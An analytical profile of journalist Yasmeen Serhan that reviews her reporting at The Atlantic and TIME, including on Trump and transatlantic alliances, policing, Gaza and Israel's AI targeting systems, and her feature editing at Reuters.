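# Yasmeen Serhan: a journalist's career at The Atlantic, TIME and Reuters

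## Education and reporting at The Atlantic

Yasmeen Serhan is an American-British journalist who covered foreign affairs from London for The Atlantic and then TIME. She has been digital features editor at Reuters since January 2025. According to USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where she studied, she oversees recurring online series at Reuters on global news and culture, AI, sports and personal finance.

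### University and the student newspaper

Serhan earned a degree in international relations and also took classes in French, Arabic and journalism. She told the college that these "helped build the foundation for my eventual career covering foreign affairs." She was also managing editor of the student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, according to *Reuters hires Serhan as digital features editor* (Roush, 2025), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News.

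That post does not fit well with a profile from about four years earlier. In eMagazines' *Behind the Page* (2020), Jessica Gable wrote that Serhan "didn't begin her career as a journalist" and had at first planned graduate study at Sciences Po, the political science university in Paris. As an account of what Serhan did first, this is wrong, or nearly so, because running a student newspaper is journalism, even if it pays little or nothing, and she went to The Atlantic shortly after graduating. Gable's sentence makes sense as a remark about Serhan's plans, since she had meant to go on studying until a fellowship changed her mind.

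It is harder to establish how much Serhan wrote as a student. Daily Trojan's *Entries by Yasmeen Serhan* includes match reports from USC's 2013 football season, a review of the drug-war documentary *Narco Cultura*, a preview of a youth orchestra's Danny Elfman programme, and two programme notices from Trojan Vision, the student television station. The notices refer to the station as "we," so presumably someone there wrote them and they appear under Serhan's name because she posted them. The same could be true of the match reports. The list is better evidence that she handled copy for several parts of the paper than that she was its football correspondent.

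### From Washington to London

Serhan started at The Atlantic in the summer of 2016. Roush gives her first title as editorial fellow, a junior, fixed-term post. An undated masthead that includes her name must date from October 2016 or later, because it lists Jeffrey Goldberg as editor in chief, a post he took that month. She worked on the news desk in Washington, D.C. According to Gable, she realised there that her university work on the Middle East and North Africa gave her an advantage as a reporter.

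On the news desk, Serhan wrote short items about the day's events. Government Executive, a site for American federal managers, republished a number of them, including pieces on $28 million wasted on camouflage for Afghan soldiers, stolen Army equipment for sale on eBay, the Washington Monument's broken elevator, and foreign press reaction to the firing of FBI director James Comey. The site picks stories for its readers, so its selection leans towards the Pentagon and the federal government and includes little of her European work from the same year. In announcing her next job, The Atlantic singled out her coverage of France's burqini ban and of European elections in which populist parties were gaining ground, as reported in InPublishing's *The Atlantic builds global reporting team*.

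Serhan's next job was at The Atlantic's new London bureau. Poynter (2017) reported that the magazine announced the ten-person bureau on March 27, 2017, under James Fallows, one of its longest-serving correspondents. The reasons were partly commercial. In FIPP's *The Atlantic opens global bureau in London*, Bob Cohn of The Atlantic pointed out that more than a quarter of the magazine's digital audience lived outside the United States. Serhan transferred some months later. The announcement of her transfer is undated, but Fallows was due in London "later this month" and another colleague was to begin a new post "this fall," so the most likely date is late summer 2017. It places her arrival at the magazine "last summer," which would be 2016.

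She had moved up quickly. According to Seven Letter's *The Atlantic expands its global reporting team*, the magazine had promoted her from fellow to assistant editor only a month earlier, a step that Roush leaves out. She had therefore been a fellow, an assistant editor and a reporter in little more than a year. Roush credits her with having "helped launch" the bureau, which seems fair since she was one of its first reporters, though Fallows was in charge. He was only arriving that month, while the culture writer Sophie Gilbert was already in the city.

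At some point in the next three years she became a staff writer. She had the title by June 2020, when it appeared in the author note on Route Fifty's *What the World Could Teach America About Policing* (2020), a republished Atlantic article. The Atlantic's masthead listed her among its staff writers in December 2020. Elaine Godfrey was the only other person from her group of seventeen on the earlier masthead who was also on that list.

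### Populism, Trump and the British alliance

Roush describes Serhan's beat as global affairs with a focus on populism and nationalism. Some of her work covered European politics directly. A photograph in the eMagazines profile shows her in Bremen before the 2019 European Parliament elections, interviewing Katarina Barley, who was then Germany's justice minister and the Social Democrats' lead candidate. The security news site Defense One republished articles of hers, including one on Russian efforts to stop Macedonia from changing its name, which the country had to do to join NATO and the European Union. But a good deal of her writing from London dealt with populism less directly, by examining how Donald Trump and Brexit were affecting old alliances.

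In *The US-UK Alliance Has Seen Better Days* (Defense One, 2019), Serhan asked how durable the alliance was and whether it could withstand another visit from a president as unpopular with the British as Trump, who made a state visit to Britain that June. She described three disagreements. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, which Britain was trying to save. Britain had decided to let the Chinese company Huawei build part of its 5G network. Trump also seemed to be encouraging Britain to leave the European Union without a withdrawal agreement, although most members of Parliament opposed doing so.

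Her sources differed, largely as their jobs would suggest. Eric Pahon, a Defense Department spokesman, called the relationship "a current reality and strength for both of us." Amanda Sloat, a former State Department official at the Brookings Institution, thought that a more aggressive American line on Iran could cause disagreement even on defence. Leslie Vinjamuri of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued that because the Trump administration was willing to tie trade to national security, it could use the disputes over Iran and Huawei to extract concessions from Britain, which would soon need a trade deal. All three are described as having spoken to "The Atlantic," and Kathy Gilsinan contributed reporting from Washington, so it is not certain which interviews Serhan conducted herself.

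Serhan concluded that the military tie was holding while the political one was weakening. The three quarrels support that conclusion well enough, but they give less support to her remark that relations were at "a low point." That remark needs some comparison with earlier ruptures, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain to abandon an invasion of Egypt. The Huawei dispute is the closest her two 2019 articles on the alliance come to technology policy. Neither article deals with AI governance, the laws, international rules and institutions that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Her article on AI in Gaza came years later, at TIME.

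Five weeks after the state visit, a British newspaper published leaked correspondence in which Sir Kim Darroch, the ambassador in Washington, called the White House "inept" and "uniquely dysfunctional." Trump announced that his government would no longer deal with Darroch. In Defense One's *Britain’s Options for Its Ambassador* (2019), Serhan saw two bad options for London. Standing by Darroch risked further damage to the alliance, and perhaps to the trade deal Trump had promised, when Britain was about to need both. Dismissing him would make Britain look as if its closest ally could bully it. It would also undercut a system that chooses ambassadors for their long diplomatic service, whereas American presidents often give such posts to campaign donors.

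The article is an analysis based on public statements by Trump and Downing Street, and on Darroch's earlier argument in The Atlantic that the relationship could outlast clashes of personality. Serhan expected the decision to fall to Theresa May's successor, either Boris Johnson or Jeremy Hunt, and ended by suggesting that Darroch might be the exception to his own rule. He was, but he resigned on July 10, before May left office. The drawbacks Serhan saw in defending or dismissing him were real, but she did not include the possibility that he would choose to leave.

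### Foreign answers to domestic problems

In 2020 the pandemic and the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer led Serhan to write a different kind of article, in which she took a problem at home and looked for people elsewhere who had already tried to solve it. Her article on policing is the fullest example. Members of the Minneapolis City Council had promised to dismantle their police department, which many Americans thought extreme, so Serhan looked for places that had done it.

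A new government took power in Georgia, the former Soviet republic, in 2004. It judged the police too corrupt to reform, dismissed about 30,000 officers and spent three years hiring a smaller force. In 2013, Camden, New Jersey, laid off more than 250 officers and started again with an emphasis on de-escalation. Violent crime in Camden then fell by 42 percent, and killings fell from 67 in 2012 to 25 in 2019.

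Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare one city before and after, without a similar city to show what would have happened anyway. Serhan also reported that Camden's new force was twice the size of the old one and paid its officers less. Camden is a poor test of dismantling itself, since people who want to cut police budgets and people who want more officers on the street could both cite it as support.

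The article is stronger on training. German recruits spend two and a half to four years in basic training, against as little as 21 weeks in the United States. Paul Hirschfield, a sociologist at Rutgers University, told Serhan that such a short course will naturally concentrate on the officer's own survival. Joachim Kersten of the German Police University said that German trainees learn to disarm people without relying on weapons, but that German officers seldom have to expect gunfire. Serhan included this second point, though it seriously complicates the case for adopting the German model elsewhere.

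She then compared the more than 1,000 people killed by American police in 2019 with 36 in Canada and 14 in Germany in 2017, and three in England and Wales in 2018. The United States has a far larger population than any of these countries. Adjusted for population, the American rate is about eighteen times the German rate but only about three times the Canadian one, so the contrast with "peer nations" depends a lot on the country chosen.

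Her last proposal concerned oversight. The United States has roughly 18,000 law-enforcement agencies and no federal body that inspects them, whereas an independent inspectorate covers the 43 in England and Wales. Lawrence Sherman, a criminologist at Cambridge University, wanted each state to set up an inspector with the power to cut funding. He had already recommended this to President Obama's task force on policing, without success. He predicted that "nothing is going to happen" at the national level but thought governors might act. Serhan similarly concluded that the models exist but that American leaders have a poor record of learning from them.

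A month later she applied the method to Britain. Serhan (2020), in *What the Coronavirus Proved About Homelessness*, asked why it had taken a pandemic to get people off the streets. Within days of the March 23 lockdown, the British government had told local authorities to shelter everyone who needed it, and they housed people in empty hotels and student dormitories. In England nearly 15,000 people got a room, including more than 90 percent of "rough sleepers," the British term for people who live on the street. At least 16 homeless people had died of COVID-19 in England and Wales, and the charity Crisis said the toll could have been much worse.

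Serhan interviewed Louise Casey, who was leading the government's effort, and Lucy Abraham, who ran the London charity Glass Door. Both stressed that with a fixed address, someone who has slept and eaten can replace a lost ID or open a bank account, and then look for work. Serhan argued from this that homelessness can be solved with enough money and political will. The evidence shows that a government can quickly house nearly all rough sleepers when hotels are empty and a virus makes delay dangerous. It does not show that a government can keep them housed once tourists return, and Serhan acknowledged that the emergency had not fully solved the problem.

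She also made the same comparison in reverse, asking why measures that Europe and North America relied on were failing in Brazil and India, where case numbers were high. "Some of those things just don't work in those countries," she told Gable, adding that if she had not thought of this, her readers probably had not either.

### How she worked

Gable's November 2020 interview with Serhan gives the most detailed account of how she produced these articles. A piece usually took about two weeks. Serhan did several interviews of 30 minutes to an hour, transcribed them to quote accurately, and kept her notes in a Google document. She described the interviews as a chance to ask people who knew far more than she did "all the 'dumb questions.'" Her editor read the draft before copyeditors, fact-checkers and the art department worked on it.

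The interview is a friendly one on a company blog, and Gable accepted Serhan's description without question. That description can be roughly checked against the policing article. Serhan quotes three academics in it, each with "told me," and each is quoted on his own specialism. If the conversations ran to the usual length, she had between an hour and a half and three hours of recording, from which she used seven quotations. She also quotes a former Georgian official from a BBC interview, and credits the BBC. The timing is consistent with her description too, since the Minneapolis council members made their promise on June 7 and the article ran that month. That leaves room for two weeks' work, though the article could have been done in less.

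The Darroch article could not have fit the pattern. Serhan published it in the same week as Trump's announcement and quoted no interviews of her own, because the ambassador resigned within two weeks.

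## From TIME's London bureau to Reuters

Serhan left The Atlantic for TIME in the summer of 2022, and her bylines narrow the date to a period of less than two months. The last entry in RealClearReligion's *Yasmeen Serhan*, an archive of links to her articles, is a piece on Gulnisa Imin, a poet serving a 17-year sentence for work that supposedly promotes "separatism." The entry is dated July 20 and doesn't name the publication, which was presumably still The Atlantic. The archive's dates run a few days late. For example, an article Serhan wrote on the eve of the Beijing Winter Olympics, which began on February 4, is listed under February 8. In early September, TIME published an article she wrote from London on the problems facing Liz Truss on her first day as prime minister, September 6.

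Queen Elizabeth II died two days after Truss took office. That day TIME ran two articles by Serhan, one on the doctors' concern for the Queen's health and one on Operation London Bridge, the official but widely known plan for her death. On September 9 Serhan wrote that the coronation was probably months away, since Elizabeth's had come 16 months after her accession. Charles III's came eight months after his. These quick explanatory pieces were closer to Serhan's work on the Washington news desk than to the articles she had described to Gable in 2020, which took two weeks.

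### The beat at TIME

Her TIME author page, *Yasmeen Serhan*, describes her as a staff writer on foreign affairs who concentrates on "the future of democracies and rising authoritarianism around the world." Roush and USC Dornsife call her a correspondent, probably a looser term for the same job. She had also covered foreign affairs at The Atlantic, according to Lawfare's *Yasmeen Serhan*. Her focus at TIME was not a sharp break from her earlier work on populism and nationalism. Roush says she had written extensively about the far right, autocracy and declining democracies, and had reported on protest movements and vaccine nationalism.

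Serhan's articles changed more than the description of her beat did. TIME's page lists fifteen from the three months to December 18, 2024, the last of them on Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Nine concern Israel, Gaza or the wider war, and four concern the American election and its consequences. The other two are about Narges Mohammadi, the Nobel laureate imprisoned in Iran, and Mahrang Baloch, an activist whom Pakistan put on a security list the day after TIME honoured her. Serhan was also publishing more than one article a week, at least twice the pace she had described at The Atlantic, although some were interviews or short explainers.

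### Trump and the allies, again

During Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, Serhan returned to her main subject of 2019, his effect on old alliances. In October the campaign filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission accusing Britain's governing Labour Party of "blatant election interference" on behalf of Kamala Harris. Part of its evidence was a LinkedIn post in which Sofia Patel, Labour's head of operations, wrote that nearly 100 current and former party staff were ready to campaign in swing states and that ten places were left.

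Serhan explained in TIME that foreigners may volunteer in American campaigns but may not contribute to them. The complaint depended on whether Patel's offer to house the volunteers counted as a contribution. A Labour spokesperson told TIME that activists travelled "at their own expense." Anand Menon, director of the London think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had done what everyone always did, but this time against a candidate "willing to lash out." Menon suspected that the campaign was laying the groundwork for legal complaints in case Trump lost. Trump won two weeks later, so his suspicion was never tested.

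The most useful part of the article is the precedent it cites, in which the Australian Labor Party and Bernie Sanders's campaign were each fined $14,500 after the party paid for delegates to campaign for him in 2016. If any penalty would be similar, Starmer had more to fear from Trump's resentment than from the law, and Serhan also saw the relationship with Washington as his most immediate concern. But she quoted no election lawyer, and her only source on who had paid for the trips was Labour itself.

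A month later, with Trump elected, *With Trump on Deck, Europe Reaches for Its Checkbook* (Serhan, 2024) looked at how the rest of Europe was preparing for him. Serhan quoted two politicians and two analysts, and reported that there was less shock than in 2016 and more calculation. Mujtaba Rahman of the consultancy Eurasia Group said European governments wanted a say in any settlement between Russia and Ukraine, and did not expect Trump to listen unless they put up a lot more money. Paying more would also let him claim an early victory, as he had over NATO spending in his first term. Georgina Wright of the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, said Europeans now understood that they needed "a credible offer." On trade, the European Commission's president had reportedly suggested buying more American natural gas to avoid tariffs. If the tariffs came anyway, Europe could retaliate against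 bourbon, motorcycles and jeans.

In 2019 Leslie Vinjamuri warned Serhan's readers that Trump could use security disputes to extract trade concessions from Britain. By 2024 the Europeans in Serhan's article assumed he would bargain this way and were discussing what to offer. They disagreed about how far to go. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said that Europe could not let its security depend on American voters every four years. Nils Schmid, a German Social Democrat, applied the same argument to France, saying that relying on French nuclear weapons would make Germany depend on the next French presidential election.

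The article covers the money in less detail than its title suggests. Ministers had pledged to spend more, but the only total Serhan gave was the 122 billion euros that the European Union had already provided to Ukraine. She reported that Germany's government had just collapsed in a dispute over its budget and that France was in a debt crisis. She then discussed which leaders might get through to Trump, naming Mark Rutte of NATO and Giorgia Meloni of Italy. The more pressing problem was surely how two governments short of money would pay for more weapons. Still, Rahman's reasoning held up well. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim for 5 percent of national output on defence and related spending by 2035, and Trump took credit for the agreement.

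### Gaza and the right to protest

In November 2024 an Israeli general, Itzik Cohen, told Israeli reporters that hardly any civilians remained in northern Gaza and that those who had left would not be allowed home. A military spokesperson soon said Cohen had meant only the city of Jabalia. Serhan asked in TIME whether Israel intended to stay in Gaza.

Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Serhan that Hamas was "severely degraded." That weakened the military case for Israel's construction in Gaza, which included bases and the Netzarim Corridor, a four-mile line that cut the territory in two. Eran Etzion, a former deputy head of Israel's National Security Council, concluded that the government was preparing for annexation and the return of settlers. Giora Eiland, a retired major general, doubted this. He said the army needed the new infrastructure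 for the winter and described captured land as a way to press Hamas to release its hostages.

Eiland had a reason to play the matter down, because he was widely regarded as the author of the "Generals' Plan," a proposal to besiege parts of Gaza until the militants came out. But he was not allied with the settlers, and he was hardly speaking for the government, since he criticised the army for failing to enforce a full siege. He and Etzion disagreed about Israel's motives but agreed that the troops would not leave soon. The evidence for a prolonged military presence was therefore much better than the evidence for resettlement, which rested on Etzion's interpretation, Benjamin Netanyahu's appointments and the demands of ministers whom Netanyahu had neither endorsed nor disowned.

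Muhammad Shehada of the Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor said many civilians had ignored orders to go south because they thought it was "a one way ticket." That winter turned out better than he or Etzion had expected. Hundreds of thousands of people went back north during the January 2025 ceasefire, and Israeli troops left the Netzarim Corridor in February, but the war resumed in March.

Serhan's December 4 article on how governments treated protests about the war fits TIME's description of her beat most closely, because it deals with democracies restricting their own citizens. She based it on the annual report of CIVICUS Monitor, which rates civic freedom in 198 countries from "open" to "repressed." She wrote that nearly a tenth of the protests authorities suppressed had involved the war or solidarity with Palestinians.

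She probably misstated that figure. According to Middle East Eye, the ten percent refers to all the violations that CIVICUS documented, including those inside the occupied Palestinian territories. Middle East Eye quoted part of the report's wording, so its version is more likely to be right. On that definition, the figure doesn't measure how often democracies suppressed demonstrations.

Her examples from individual countries are better evidence. France had banned some protests outright as a security risk. American police had arrested or detained more than 3,100 people at campus protests, the vast majority of them peaceful. German authorities had cancelled events, raided activists' homes and barred Ghassan Abu Sitta, a British-Palestinian surgeon, from 29 European countries, a ban later overturned. CIVICUS had also lowered Germany's rating from "open" to "narrowed" in 2023, but Tara Petrović,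 who co-wrote the report, told Serhan that this was widely attributed to the treatment of climate activists. Serhan included that explanation, without which readers might have blamed the downgrade on Gaza.

Serhan interviewed only Petrović for the article, and no German or French official defended the restrictions in it. Petrović also said the protests had demonstrably affected policy, because several countries had withheld weapons from Israel or restored funding to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Governments may have had other reasons for both decisions, and Serhan reported the claim without testing it.

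Serhan also appeared on *Oh God, What Now?*, a British politics podcast from Podmasters that grew out of the campaign against Brexit and was formerly called Remainiacs. In a spring 2024 episode, she joined Dorian Lynskey, Ros Taylor and Hugo Rifkind on a panel to discuss the coming local elections and the Conservative government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. One undated Podmasters description of the show lists her among the regulars and another omits her, but Roush still called her a regular panelist in January 2025.

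### Editing at Reuters

On January 6, 2025, less than three weeks after the last article on Serhan's TIME page, Roush reported that Reuters had hired her as digital features editor. The TIME page still lists her as a staff writer, but it is out of date. Her Bluesky profile gives the Reuters title, and Serhan (2026) was promoting Reuters features there as late as June 16, 2026.

Apart from running a student newspaper and spending a month as an assistant editor in 2017, she had worked as a reporter. USC Dornsife's *Wire News Editor* describes her as "focused on growing as an editor," with the long-term goal of writing a book. The profile was written after the move, so it is better evidence of what she wants from the job than of why she took it.

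Her Bluesky posts give a fair idea of what the job involves. Of thirty posts between November 2025 and June 2026, all but one promote the recurring series. Serhan presumably had a hand in many of the articles she links to, since her job is to oversee series of this kind and she writes of "our latest City Memo" and "our latest Emotional Currency," though a link does not prove that she edited a particular article.

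City Memo is a travel series in which Reuters journalists explain how to visit the places they know "like a local." Charlotte Van Campenhout covered Antwerp, and the agency's Cairo bureau chief covered Cairo. Guides to Milan and Cortina came out around the start of the Winter Olympics there. The format suits a news agency because it already has people living in these cities.

Emotional Currency, a column on the emotional side of personal finance, began in December 2025. It profiles people in their twenties and thirties, starting with a 28-year-old who had lived at home and saved a six-figure sum. A February instalment described a couple who talked about money in their first weeks of dating, and Serhan promoted it with a survey in which three-quarters of young adults found financial literacy attractive in a partner. USC Dornsife credits her with overseeing several series, including one on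 sports, which is presumably Inside Track. AI&Us covers artificial intelligence.

Serhan still reports for one series, Culture Current, which consists of question-and-answer interviews. Her posts promote sixteen of them. She writes that she interviewed the writer Stefan Fatsis, the climber Alex Honnold and the chef Asma Khan. She probably also interviewed the war photographer Lynsey Addario, since she writes "we discuss" in her post about that interview. A colleague did three others, and she names no interviewer for the rest. Some guests would have suited her old beat, such as Francesca Albanese, a UN rapporteur whom the United States had sanctioned, and the Palestinian rapper Tamer Nafar. Others fall outside it, including a 101-year-old woman who has served coffee in Italy since 1958.

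The timing of the interviews varies. Serhan spoke to Honnold a week after he climbed the Taipei 101 skyscraper without a rope on live television, and asked how he had handled the pressure. Her conversation with Fatsis, about the words that dictionaries had added in 2025, was less urgent. It took place in December and Reuters published it in January, according to the introduction, which beadon copied to the technology site Slashdot in *Stefan Fatsis on the words that defined 2025*.

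Khan, who runs the London restaurant Darjeeling Express, spoke to Serhan from Kolkata in February 2026. *Culture Current* (2026), a reprint in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, ends with Reuters' name but has no byline, so its readers could not have known who interviewed Khan.

Several of Serhan's eight questions are about Khan's culinary tour of India, cookbook, lecture and restaurant, but Khan used them to make an argument about trade. She said Western diners feel virtuous eating jackfruit instead of meat, while the farmers who grow it for them borrow money for fertiliser and go into debt. She also said that the earth produces an ingredient because the body needs it. For an article at The Atlantic or TIME, Serhan would probably have taken the first claim to an agricultural economist and dropped the second. Because this is a question-and-answer interview, both appear as Khan made them,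 and readers have to judge them for themselves. Serhan did press her on whether seasonal cooking was practical in Britain. Khan cited beetroot from the Fens, near Cambridge, and aloo gobi matar, a classic Indian vegetarian dish that she makes with British potatoes and cauliflower.

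## Artificial intelligence in Serhan's reporting and editing

Serhan wrote at least two articles about artificial intelligence at TIME, both in her last four months there. One was a short profile of the European official behind the EU's AI law. The other was a much longer article about how the Israeli military used AI to choose targets in Gaza. At Reuters she has mostly dealt with AI through features on everyday life, some of them by other writers.

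### Europe's AI law

In September 2024 Serhan profiled Thierry Breton, then the European Commission's internal market chief, for TIME's list of the hundred most influential people in AI. The profile, *Thierry Breton* (2024), is mainly about how he helped get the AI Act passed. Serhan called the act, which had come into force that August, the world's first law on AI. It was the first comprehensive one, but China's rules on generative AI had been in force for a year.

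Breton told her that the final talks between the Commission, the European Parliament and the 27 member states took 38 hours. He called himself an "honest broker" between them, though the Commission was one of the parties and had drafted the law. He also said he already knew many of the people involved because they had at times been "my partners, my competitors, my customers." Serhan presented this as a qualification. Others might see a conflict of interest, but she quoted only Breton.

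A hostile interview would be out of place in a list of influential people, but the profile leaves out what the negotiators spent 38 hours arguing about. One of the main disputes was over binding rules for the large models behind chatbots, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted a few weeks earlier. Breton resigned eleven days after the profile came out, following a quarrel with the Commission's president.

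Serhan does not appear to have written about AI in elections or about the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A colleague covered the summit's outcome in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023).

The AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes. Serhan covered such systems three months after the Breton profile.

### The targeting systems in Gaza

*How Israel Uses AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024), which TIME published on December 18, is about three AI targeting systems, which analyse intelligence data and suggest people or buildings for a military to attack. The Gospel suggests buildings where militants may be operating. Lavender picks out suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, from commanders to foot soldiers. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks those people's phones so that the military can attack them, often at home, where officers take a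 suspect's presence as confirmation of his identity. The strike may also kill his family or everyone else in the building.

Human Rights Watch (2024) described Lavender slightly more precisely, as a system that rates people on their suspected ties to armed groups. Someone still has to decide what rating makes a person a target, and a lower threshold puts more people on the list, including more who do not belong there. Serhan's article does not mention this decision, or a fourth tool on Human Rights Watch's list, which used mobile phone tracking to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza.

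Nearly everything in the article about targeting after October 7, 2023 comes from the Israeli online outlet +972 Magazine. Serhan credits the magazine and writes that it first detailed the systems "a year ago." That is right for the Gospel, which +972 described in November 2023. Lavender became public only in April 2024, when +972 and its sister publication Local Call released a second investigation, as Fortune (2024) reported at the time. They disclosed "Where's Daddy?" in the same investigation.

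Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind that work, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of the Gaza operations. They told him that officers deferred to Lavender although they knew it was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds confirming a target, which could mean only checking that the person was male. Abraham also reported that the army considered it acceptable to kill 15 to 20 noncombatants when targeting an ordinary Hamas fighter, and as many as 100 when targeting a commander. He wrote that in earlier conflicts the army had not accepted any noncombatant deaths when targeting an ordinary fighter.

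According to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), these errors arose because Lavender sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. The passage also states that officers attacked targets at home, usually at night with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there.

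According to +972, Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 were marked by mistake. This figure is only a rough guide to the harm, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. +972 also reported that the error rate came from the army's own check of a few hundred names.

### What Serhan added

Serhan's interviewees compared AI targeting with earlier practice, offered some interpretation and discussed the law at length. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at Hebrew University in Jerusalem and former legal adviser in the Israeli military, made the comparison. He told her that when he served in the target room between 2010 and 2015, about 20 intelligence officers needed around 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets. "Today, the AI will do that in a week," he said. His figures for the earlier period work out to about 20 to 25 officer-days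 per target.

Mimran's comparison is rougher than it looks. He left the target room years before Israel first used AI in a war, in 2021, so his account of the new system does not come from working there. He also did not say how many officers work alongside the software during the week he describes. His figures suggest that the lists grow far faster than before, but they do not measure how much labour the software saves.

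The 20 to 25 officer-days were spent finding targets, while the 20-second check was for approving one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 200 to 250 targets in 67 to 83 minutes. If approval really took that little time, it did almost nothing to slow a system that could fill the list in a week.

Serhan was right to be cautious in writing that the programs "may help explain" the pace of the bombing. She reported 6,000 airstrikes in the first five days of the war, or 1,200 a day, though the Israeli air force's announcement at the time referred to 6,000 bombs, and a single strike can use several. Mimran's estimate works out at about 29 to 36 targets a day, and Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has given a figure of 100 a day for the 2021 war. Both rates are far too low to account for the opening bombardment. Presumably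 the military was mostly working through targets it had stored beforehand, some of which AI may have suggested.

The article's evidence also indicates that the rules of engagement mattered more than the software. Abraham told Serhan that the decision to bomb private houses was "the number one factor for the civilian casualties in Gaza." People made that decision, he said, and AI let them apply it on a much larger scale.

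Serhan's comparison with the 2021 war supports him. Israel used AI in that war too, but under rules ostensibly meant to limit civilian deaths, such as dropping a small charge on a roof to warn the people inside. The fighting lasted 11 days and killed 232 Palestinians. In the later war, Israel suspended some of those rules. Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, told TIME five days after the Hamas attack that this time there would be no knock on the roof. By December 2024 the war had killed more than 44,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry, whose count the United States and the United Nations consider reliable. The later war was much longer and had larger aims, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules, but it does make it hard to blame the software alone.

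### Automation bias and the law

The law of war has no special rules for software that suggests targets. Serhan explained that the general rules apply to any weapon, whether a crossbow, a tank or an AI-powered database. Distinction requires an army to direct its attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires an army to do what is feasible to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians. Whether using Lavender is legal therefore depends on what officers do with its suggestions.

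The experts' main worry was automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's output is correct unless something shows otherwise. Adil Haque, the executive editor of the law blog Just Security, explained to Serhan why this conflicts with the law. An army may not attack a person without very strong evidence that he is a lawful target. An officer who receives a name from an AI system may reverse that burden of proof by assuming the person is a target and looking only for an obvious reason to remove him. Lawyers disagree about how strong the evidence must be, but Haque's point applies whatever the threshold.

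In the check that Abraham's source described, for example, an officer checks the target's sex. This will catch the mistake if Lavender marks a woman as a fighter. But if Lavender marks a civilian man who has friends among the fighters, the officer will approve him, since that error would take investigation to find. Such errors also undermine proportionality, because killing a man who was never a fighter brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family.

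Abraham accepted that there was a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve what a machine proposes. But he argued that a person who comes in late and acts as "a formal rubber stamp" does not supervise effectively. That seems right, provided his sources described normal practice. Six officers' accounts are enough to show that hasty approval happened, but not how common it was across the military.

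The Israeli military said in a June 2024 statement that the Gospel and Lavender only "help intelligence analysts review and analyze existing information," were not the sole basis for choosing a target, and did not select targets autonomously. A spokesperson told TIME that analysts verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. The military did not specifically dispute the 10 percent error rate or the 20-second checks, and it did not comment on the numbers of civilian deaths it supposedly allowed.

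The military's statements and Abraham's account could all be true, because an analyst can formally verify every target while spending only 20 seconds on each. Silence about a figure does not confirm it, since armies often decline to discuss how they work. Serhan obtained one new detail from Mimran and another attendee, who said a senior military official likened the tools to "glorified Excel sheets" at a conference in Jerusalem in May 2024. The official meant to play down their importance, but the comparison is not very reassuring, because people often trust spreadsheets that contain mistakes.

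A scholar at West Point, the US military academy, offered a better defence of the tools, observing that more information could make targeting more accurate. Serhan thought this might have been true in 2021, and quoted a UN official who had spoken of "a huge sophistication" in the Israeli strikes. This is the weakest passage in the article. Serhan called the official, Matthias Schmale, the head of the refugee agency UNRWA, but he ran only its operations in Gaza, and he soon apologised for the remark.

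His remark was also about a different kind of accuracy. A bomb can hit the listed apartment exactly even though the man who lives there should never have been on the list. More data would help with that problem only if it was relevant and someone had time to use it. Not all of West Point's legal scholars share the optimistic view. Another post from its Lieber Institute argues that the reported error rate may mean Lavender misidentified thousands of civilians, and that false positives in such systems can worsen the harm to civilians.

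### Ukraine and the proposals for new rules

TIME also ran the article under a headline suggesting that Israel's use of AI might be setting a new norm in warfare. For evidence from outside Israel, Serhan turned to Ukraine. The chief executive of the American software company Palantir had told TIME in 2023 that its software was "responsible for most of the targeting" against Russia. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Other experts said AI was used in Ukraine mainly for support and information.

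Anna Mysyshyn, who directs a Ukrainian watchdog called the Institute of Innovative Governance, told Serhan she worried about what would happen after the war to technologies such as Clearview AI's facial recognition. Her concern is reasonable but mostly about privacy. Serhan acknowledged that the issues in Gaza had been less prominent in Ukraine, where most of the fighting was on battlefields. Serhan's examples therefore show that AI targeting is spreading, but give much less reason to think that other armies will copy Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told her more generally that policy was falling far behind the technology, and that the systems used so far were probably modest compared with those to come.

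One of the article's two proposals for AI governance comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a new legal instrument to ensure human control and accountability. The Red Cross position paper that Serhan linked to is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Both the Israeli military and Abraham say that Lavender suggests targets to people, who then approve them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover Lavender unless it also set a standard for how carefully people must check suggested targets.

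Peter Welch, a Democratic senator from Vermont, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act. It would require the US Defense Department to keep a catalogue of the AI systems it deploys domestically, their risks, and any sharing or export of them abroad. The catalogue would better inform Congress but would not limit what the military could do with the systems. In September, Welch and fellow Democratic senator Dick Durbin had also written to Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, urging him to help set international norms.

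Both of Welch's efforts had little time left when the article appeared. His bill expired with that Congress sixteen days later, on January 3, 2025, and Blinken left office later that month. Serhan had been covering Trump's return to power for weeks and could have told her readers about these deadlines. The Red Cross and the UN secretary-general had asked governments to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the talks in Geneva worked by consensus, so a few opposed governments could block it.

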